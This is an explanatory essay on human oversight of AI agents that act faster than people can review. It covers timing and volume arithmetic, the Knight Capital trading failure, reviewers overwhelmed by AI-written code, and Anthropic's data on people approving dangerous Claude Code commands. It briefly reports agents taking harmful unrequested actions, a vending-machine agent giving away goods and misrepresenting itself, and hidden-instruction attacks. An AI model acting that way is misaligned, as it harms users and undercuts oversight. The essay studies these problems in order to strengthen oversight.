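# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Act Faster Than People Can Follow

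## What human oversight is, and why speed is a problem for it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch it while it is in use, with the power to correct or stop it, to reduce harm. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Oversight depends on a person being able to keep up with what the system does. This is harder with AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many actions of their own, such as running commands or sending messages.

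*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented but ordinary case. The head of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an agent, which sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students and journalists, to whom she owes different degrees of confidentiality. Suppose, as the paper does not, that her university also requires her to sign off the agent's work every evening. At forty items an hour, she would have 320 to review after an eight-hour day, and spending two minutes on each would take ten hours and forty minutes. So she scrolls down the list, checks one or two items and approves them all. If one reply told a journalist about an unpublished result, she approves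 that too, hours after it was sent.

She could make the agent ask her before every message, but Baum and colleagues point out that she would then be making each decision herself again and would lose her reason for using an agent. She could instead review the general pattern of its work from time to time. This would take little effort, but she would probably miss the one reply that mattered.

### Three positions for the overseer

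*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition. It treats oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns and trains particular people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. On this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harms less likely or less severe. By that measure, the evening sign-off in the example is worth almost nothing, however complete the paperwork. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which the overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

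People can oversee an AI system in three ways. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, like a doctor who reads a system's treatment recommendation and decides whether to follow it. A human on the loop watches the system act without prior approval and can step in. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight at the institute, said that agents tend to move people from in the loop to on the loop, because an agent may act on its own recommendation. In anticipatory oversight, a person decides before the system acts what it may do and when it needs approval.

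The three kinds of oversight can work together. If the group head makes a rule that every message to a journalist must wait for her approval, she exercises anticipatory oversight by making the rule, and she puts herself back in the loop for those few messages.

Some oversight is also much slower. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient from the developer who tracks the system's results over many patients and retrains it when those results drift. The developer may work from weeks of data and does not need to react quickly, so this kind of oversight can work even when the system is fast. However, it protects only future patients and does not help a patient whose report was already wrong.

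Before there were AI agents, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who supervised a computer running a process they had once operated by hand. Baum and colleagues give his account of the supervisor's job as five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it as it works, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The group head is planning when she decides which mail the agent may handle, teaching when she writes its instructions, and learning when she revises them after a bad week.

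Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six functions rather than five. The extra one, between monitoring and intervening, is discovering when the machine has failed or finished. Another six-part list, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has diagnosing problems in that place. The five-part list includes both under "monitor", which obscures how much work they involve. A person can have the log open and not notice that anything is wrong, or notice and not know why. Each of these steps takes time, during which the machine keeps running.

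Monitoring is also the function that people perform worst over long periods, because their attention drifts and they get used to odd readings. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision has to happen mainly through planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They also caution against assuming that Sheridan's framework applies at all, because he developed it for physical processes with a clear ground truth, where an instrument can show whether the process is on course. There is no such instrument for judging whether a letter to a disappointed student struck the right tone.

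### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, is the classic statement of the timing problem. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in living things and machines. In the article, he disputed the comfortable belief of his day that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like.

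Wiener conceded that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could not comprehend "sooner or later", but he pointed out that understanding it might take longer than the machine takes to do its work, or might take years. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so a machine no more intelligent than its makers could finish a task before they understood how it was doing it. Their criticism might then be correct but too late to matter. Wiener compared them to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can react.

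Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because a person needs to know when to use it. This part of his argument is less well known but matters more for oversight. He compared the supervisor of a machine that processes data faster than any person can follow to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. The supervisor similarly lacks timely information, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

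From this, Wiener concluded that before starting a machine they cannot effectively interfere with later, people had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. This is the argument for anticipatory oversight, and Wiener made it 66 years before the paper by Baum and colleagues.

Part of Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the passage "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic." Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of the programmer, who either specified them in advance or wrote the rules from which they follow. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article for *Fortune*, reported that Samuel also believed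 a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, and that people's control over even a brain-like machine would grow as their understanding grew.

Samuel's reply bears on what Wiener had written about machines that show originality and about the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. It does not answer the argument about time, which requires only that the machine be faster than people, not that it have a will or work by magic. Samuel's own explanation of his defeats at checkers supports that premise. According to Burck, he attributed them to the machine's memory, accuracy and "prodigious speed", which let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Even someone who had written every rule in such a program could not check the analysis during the game.

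Samuel still disagreed with Wiener two decades later, calling his fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) and pointing to the good that computers had done. That seems a reasonable judgment of the computers of 1981, but it relies on how things had turned out so far. Samuel also notes in the same short text that computers had become much faster and more complex since the early 1950s, so the gap that worried Wiener had widened.

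### Four meanings of "faster"

"Faster than we can follow" can mean at least four different things, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

"Faster than people can follow" may refer to the speed of a single action. As in Wiener's example of the driver, the action takes effect before a person can react, even if anyone could understand it at a glance. When an agent sends an email or deletes a file, people have no time to object unless someone has built in a delay. A compulsory delay before sending would completely solve this version of the problem.

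A delay would do little when the problem is the number of actions. None of the 320 items on the group head's list is hard to judge, and she could have caught any one of them, but she cannot read them all. Baum and colleagues describe agents as producing streams of small actions that each carry low stakes but sometimes have severe consequences together. A second reviewer would halve the load here, but would not help with an action that takes effect in a fraction of a second.

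Long unattended runs are also a problem, even when the system is slow. A person could have counted the bottles as they came off the bottle factory's line, but the harm occurred because nobody looked for six months. An agent that makes a wrong assumption in its first ten minutes and works from it all night goes wrong in the same way. Its user needs a checkpoint partway through the run more than she needs to react faster.

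The last meaning is the difficulty of the work. Even with a week to review a single document that arrived during working hours, the person who has to approve it may be unable to understand it.

The best-known figure for AI agents, the "time horizon", belongs under this last heading, although people often read it as if it belonged under the third. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and works out the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current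 tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said were not robust. The current value for the strongest models is therefore uncertain, though probably high.

The time horizon is measured in hours of human work. A horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours. The agent may finish such a task in a fraction of that time, and the figure does not mean that anyone could safely leave it alone for 16 hours. A skilled reviewer who redid the task independently to compare results would need about two working days. Checking can take much less time than doing the task, as when a programmer runs a set of tests on finished code. The time horizon does not measure how long checking takes, which would be more useful for oversight.

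All four meanings concern whether a person can intervene in time, whether they understand what they are approving, or both. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry out the action. A person can have one without the other. For example, an operator with a hand on the stop button may not know when to press it, which is Wiener's ataxia, and an auditor may fully understand a failure a week too late to prevent the damage.

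The group head fails on both counts, since the mail has gone and she has not read it. If the agent held every message until she signed off in the evening, she could stop any of them in time, but she would still have 320 items to review and would not have the ten hours needed to review them. She would have formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but little real authority, because that depends on knowing what the messages say.

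## Too little time to intervene and too many actions to check

Before it switches the system on, an organisation can use simple arithmetic to work out whether an arrangement will leave people too little time to step in, or more actions than they can check, as the group head's arrangement did.

### The timing condition

A person can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

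The left-hand side is the response time. Both sides are measured from when the fault starts, which may be well before any alarm sounds, so the time to notice includes any delay before the first sign of trouble.

Nuclear engineers already apply a version of this test. NUREG-1921, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on fires at power plants, tells analysts to estimate how long operators need to detect a problem, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out, including the time to walk to the equipment and put on protective clothing. An action counts as feasible only if operators have more time than this after the warning reaches them. Otherwise, the analyst leaves the action out of the safety calculation or assumes that the operators are certain to fail. The guidance calls for a range of crew times as well as an average, because a slow crew may miss a deadline that an average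 crew would just meet.

*Operator Response Time*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), defines the term in its title as the time between an alarm and the moment when action is required. The term can mislead because it refers to the time available, which does not depend on how quickly anyone responds.

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong files from a shared drive, and the drive permanently erases deleted files after 30 minutes. The person in charge takes 5 minutes to notice, 15 to work out what is happening, 5 to decide what to do and 2 to cut off the agent's access. The total is 27 minutes, so she saves the files with 3 minutes to spare. If she is at lunch and takes 10 minutes to notice, the total is 32 minutes and she loses them.

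A better alarm would shorten only the time she takes to notice the problem. A better display, showing at once which files the agent had deleted and on whose instructions, would shorten the time she takes to understand it. A stop button would shorten only the time she takes to stop the agent, saving her at most 2 minutes out of 27. To decide faster, she needs a rule made in advance about when to stop the agent. Such a rule can also remove most of the time for understanding, because if she must stop the agent whenever it deletes more than a hundred files, she does not need to know why it deleted them.

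Improving one step does not make up for a missing one. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive on alarms at hazardous sites, treats the sensor and alarm, the operator's response, and the equipment that carries out that response as parts of a single safety function. On that view, an alarm that nobody answers does not reduce the risk.

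The other way to meet the condition is to lengthen the time available. For agents that take irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for confirmation prompts before high-impact steps and for undo functions where technically feasible. A prompt holds the step until somebody answers. Work can pile up in the meantime, so the paper proposes software that traces which planned actions depend on that step and lets the agent carry on with the rest. Once the person has decided, the software checks the waiting actions against current conditions before running them.

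### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the events in enough detail to test each term of the timing condition. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

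The software split each customer's order into smaller ones. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.

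When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

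Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives a loss of about $10.2 million for each minute of delay, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average, since the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the positions. Some of the harm was irreversible within seconds, but intervening at any later minute would still have prevented more, so the timing condition need not involve a single deadline.

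Knight's first chance to notice the problem came at about 8:01, when an internal system began sending automated emails to a group of staff. The 97 emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The first email gave 89 minutes of warning before the market opened, nearly twice as long as the faulty trading lasted. Someone who had read and understood it could have worked out the problem before Knight lost any money.

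When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where these came from because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not display account limits, so anyone using it had to know them already. The limit for this account was $2 million. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions grew by that amount in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit.

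Knight's technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. A quicker way to change the servers would only have let them make this mistake sooner. Gaube and colleagues include the risk of an incorrect intervention among the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible. As happened at Knight, a person under time pressure may act on a wrong diagnosis and add to the harm.

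Knight's staff could have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the fault. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the damage to about $51 million. But Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had to decide during the emergency whether to cut off a router that was also handling legitimate orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges.

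Knight's router was conventional software, and its engineers did not find the fault in time even though they could read every line of the code. An AI agent's behaviour comes partly from training rather than written instructions, so its faults are likely to take even longer to understand.

### The volume condition

The second calculation concerns how many people it takes to check a system's actions:

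reviewers needed = actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose that a company runs 50 agents, each of which takes 20 actions an hour that the company would want a person to review. That makes 1,000 reviews an hour. At two minutes each, they take 2,000 minutes, so the company needs 34 reviewers. If it employs only three, they have an average of 10.8 seconds per action, which is not enough time to read a page.

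Thirty-four is also a minimum, because that many reviewers would be enough only if they worked all 60 minutes of the hour and the actions arrived evenly. If each reviewer spends 45 minutes of the hour on reviews, the company needs 45 of them. The company also cannot count people who are busy with other work. The NRC applies this rule to fires. An operator who may have to carry out a safety action during a fire cannot also serve in the fire brigade for that fire. In an office, the person assigned to review often has another full-time job.

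If the three reviewers insist on two minutes per action and the agents wait for approval, the reviewers have time to intervene, but they can clear only 90 actions an hour, and the other 910 join a queue. After eight hours, the queue holds 7,280 actions, which would take the reviewers another 81 hours to clear. The company will be under strong pressure to let the agents proceed without waiting.

Hiring all 34 reviewers would defeat much of the purpose of having agents, because each agent would take 40 minutes of a reviewer's time for every hour it ran. Having the group head approve every message would defeat much of the purpose too.

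The company can also change the other two quantities in the formula. It can reduce the minutes per review with better tools, such as ones that show the reviewer what an action will alter, and it can reduce the number of actions that need a review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that speed and volume can undermine direct review, but denies that people must therefore check every action. It argues for restricting what a system can do without further authorisation, so that people can concentrate on the decisions with the greatest potential impact. In the example, three reviewers have time to check 9 per cent of the actions at two minutes each. Whether that is adequate depends on how well the company chooses which actions to review and on what the other 91 per cent can do.

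### A company whose output outgrew its reviewers

There is good evidence of how one mid-sized software company responded to this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

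Because developers started using AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting, then subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They did this for the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months, including 113 who had no recorded AI use in the tools' logs.

Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI use probably did not cause all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is an increase of 46 per cent at the level of AI use reached by the end. They are more confident of the direction than of the exact size. Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever its cause. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per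 cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The changes also got longer. The median pull request went from 35 lines to 61, which should have increased the minutes needed for each review as well. The company absorbed the difference as follows:

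| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had no capacity left for more detailed work, although an approval without comment may also come from a careful reviewer who had nothing to add. About nine times as many changes went without any human review, but this estimate is very rough because the percentages and the volume may not start from the same month.

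Detailed review did not get faster either. Before the increase, nine out of ten pull requests with a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because fewer changes went through this kind of review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that a bottleneck in oversight gives organisations a reason to oversee less. The company's response fits that warning, although the company also added a lot of automated review.

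It is not clear that the code got worse. Developers merged roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If reviewers had been letting through many more obvious faults, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues also looked at whether the developer responsible for an AI-written change opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week. Bug fixes were more common than after other changes, but so were pull requests for new features. These developers seem to have been busier in general, rather than spending the extra effort on repairing their own work.

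These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They may even mean that the automated reviewers were good substitutes, or that the human reviews they replaced had never caught many serious faults. But a developer reverts a change only after someone has found something wrong with it, and fewer people were now reading the code. The revert rate doesn't include undiscovered security holes or code that works today but will be hard to maintain in two years. The company may also have used AI more for safer changes. The number of faults can also grow while the revert rate stays flat, since three times as many changes at the same rate means three times as many reverts. He and colleagues say they cannot rule out harm to quality.

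The company also had many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools. These conditions were unusually favourable to using AI, so its doubling of output may not be typical. Missed mistakes are also easier to undo in software, where developers can often reverse a bad change the next day. The group head cannot take back a message that a journalist has already read.

### Why nobody supervises anti-lock brakes

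A sceptic could reply that machines already act faster than people can follow. When a car's wheels are about to lock, its anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second. The driver cannot follow this, let alone approve it, and nobody thinks she should. Anti-lock brakes make driving safer even though they fail the timing condition completely.

Speed alone does not make a system unsafe. People can leave anti-lock brakes alone because the brakes can only adjust the pressure on the wheels, and only while the driver is already braking. Engineers can also test them on ice, gravel and wet roads before anyone buys the car, and the wheels of the customer's car will obey the same physics. The main ways in which the brakes fail are known, so designers can prepare for these failures, for example with a warning light and ordinary brakes that still work when the anti-lock system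 does not. People supervised this system during design and testing.

*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes a more ambitious case of the same kind. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, the software may make any driving decision that keeps the car within certain limits of position and speed. For instance, the car must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. One can prove that cars will never collide if they all obey the rules, so nobody has to watch each decision, even though the software learned to drive through machine learning. But such a proof is possible only where people fully understand how the system and its surroundings behave, as they do with braking distances.

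Knight's router was as automatic as a set of brakes but far more dangerous, because it lacked some of these features. It only sent orders, but it had no effective limit on how many. Knight had stopped testing Power Peg years earlier and had not prepared for the failure that occurred.

AI agents usually lack all three features, although not to the same degree. The range of action is the easiest to fix, because whoever sets up an agent chooses which tools and accounts it can use. An agent that can only move mail between folders is fairly similar to a brake, and its owner can easily undo its mistakes. But a general-purpose agent that can run commands, spend money and write to strangers has about as wide a range of action as its user.

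Reliable testing is harder for an agent than for brakes, because an agent meets situations its testers did not think of, including people trying to exploit it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suitable products but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system was then tried at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its success at Anthropic had been a poor guide to how it would perform at the *Journal*. Both trials took place in 2025, and newer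 models may well do better.

The vending machine agent also failed in a way that Anthropic probably hadn't prepared for. During the first trial, Claude announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to contact Anthropic's security team when someone pointed out that it was a computer program. A designer can fit a warning light for a worn sensor because worn sensors are a familiar problem. Anthropic could still have limited the damage from an unforeseen failure by restricting how much the agent could spend and whom it could contact. These limits make an agent more like a brake, but they also prevent it from doing some of the work people want agents to do.

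## What human reviewers catch, and how they lose the skill to catch it

Many products make an agent ask permission instead of limiting it tightly. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, worked this way by default until August 2026. Before running a command or changing a file, it showed the user a prompt and waited for an answer. This puts a human in the loop at nearly every step, and she can take as long as she likes to decide. How well this protects her depends on how many of the bad commands she stops.

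### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured whether human reviewers catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment and answer its permission prompts as they appeared. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured.

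They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction:

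| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only about 5 per cent of those it missed. The result is based on only six commands, but it suggests that people are a weak backstop for the classifier because they tend to miss the same commands.

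Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, which would explain part of the drop.

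Anthropic published these results in the announcement that "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most prompts, would become the default for many customers. It therefore had a commercial interest in the outcome, and an independent repeat would be stronger evidence. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own company's database was at risk might read more carefully. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them look better than ordinary users. It is hard to say whether the study overestimates or underestimates ordinary users overall, but they would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

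It is also unclear how much the testers knew. The article's text calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart calls them developers. Someone who does not understand a command may approve it even after reading it closely. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the caption in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely, but pointed out that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in what an agent reads.

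Anthropic still advises customers to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. In the experiment, people missed six out of every seven dangerous commands while answering a stream of prompts. The advice makes more sense if people do much better when they examine only a few important changes, which the experiment did not measure.

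According to the same article, Anthropic re-examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the difference could arise from their keeping manual approval for their riskiest work.

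### Why a rejection rate is not a detection rate

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click through them without reviewing them.

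The experiment supports that conclusion better than the approval rate does. The approval rate can be used to calculate only the share of all prompts that a person rejects. Calculating her detection rate, the share of dangerous prompts that she rejects, requires knowing which prompts were dangerous.

Suppose that an agent issues 10,000 prompts and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejected those 10 and nothing else would approve 99.9 per cent, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. Someone who rejected 300 prompts at random would match their 97 per cent approval rate exactly, but on average would stop only 0.3 of the dangerous ones. If the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment applied here, the results would be:

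| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts stopped, out of 10 | Dangerous prompts let through |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| Classifier (89%) | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Tester early in a session (17%) | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Average tester (13.6%) | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts (5%) | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Person who rejects 3% at random | 0.3 | 9.7 |

After 50 prompts, a tester does little better than someone who rejects prompts at random. If a user rejected 300 prompts and stopped 1.4 dangerous ones, almost all the other commands she rejected would be harmless ones she did not want, such as a test she preferred to run herself.

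A reviewer could stop all 10 dangerous commands by rejecting everything, so false alarms matter too. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on its own employees' work, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, it would block about 40 harmless commands here as well as the 9 dangerous ones.

The increase from 93 to 97 per cent may have occurred because better models proposed fewer commands that people did not want, so it does not show that users became less careful. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans does not measure how many dangerous plans users would notice, since a user may turn down a safe plan because she prefers another approach. It does show that users readily disagree with Claude when it offers them a real choice. Users may think more about plans because plans are less frequent and describe the work in ordinary language, or they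 may find more in them to object to.

Many users also avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have at some point bypassed the permission system or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check.

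### Do experienced users oversee less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

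Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they oversee the agent. A beginner who approves each action beforehand rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, a shift from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the increase less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91 per cent of turns still ran without an interruption.

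Interruptions measure detection poorly for the same reason rejections do. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most interruptions seem to be ordinary management of the work.

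In a footnote, Anthropic gives several other possible reasons for the increase. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code's default settings also pushed newcomers towards approving each action, so some may have switched to the settings they had wanted from the start. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that experienced users may oversee more than beginners do. It draws on a distinction between someone whose approval a process requires and someone who stands outside the process and can correct it. On this view, only the second person is an overseer, and someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight. A beginner who clicks "yes" 200 times would then oversee the agent less than an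 experienced user who watches it and stops it twice.

This depends on her watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow from her desk, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who leaves her desk during one of those is not on the loop. She may also see a mistake only after it has taken effect, which matters less in software because developers can often undo it. On the service through which other companies use Claude in their own products, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email, though that would still be 80 in every 10,000 actions.

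Interrupting is a different kind of oversight from approving, and probably a better use of attention for work that users can undo. It is worse for irreversible actions, unless something else holds them until a person has looked at them. The February data cannot show which style catches more mistakes. That would take an experiment like the one with the 1,053 testers, with known errors planted in work that some people approve step by step and others watch and interrupt.

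### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People miss machine errors for at least two reasons, which need different remedies. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it can affect even a rested person on her first decision of the day. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention that develops over many routine requests for approval.

Evidence of automation bias long predates AI agents. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking other instruments. They erred around 55 per cent of the time when the information they needed was available. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column, describes an experiment at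 Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

Trust was partly reasonable in these cases, because checking takes effort and a machine that has been right the last hundred times will probably be right the next time. But a radiologist whose AI system is nearly always correct may gradually stop examining the scan and look only to confirm what the system has marked. She will then agree with it even on the rare scan where it is wrong, when the hospital needs her to catch the error.

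In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 per cent after 50 prompts. Fatigue therefore explains at most about 12 percentage points, and most of the failures would have happened without it. Automation bias probably caused many of those. Some testers may also have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from other software, failed to understand the command or assumed that nothing in a test environment could matter. A break after every 40 prompts would help with fatigue but not with these other causes.

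### Bainbridge's irony

Automation bias and fatigue affect how people use skills they still have. Over months or years, people may also lose the skills themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic argument about this, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents. According to the 2026 paper's summary of the argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, which leaves her least prepared to intervene when it matters most.

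The machine takes over the routine cases that gave the operator her practice and leaves her with the rare cases it cannot handle, which need the most skill. A more reliable machine gives her even less practice, because it fails less often. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing her own. She can still check what is on the page, but she may lose the ability to notice when a necessary clause is missing.

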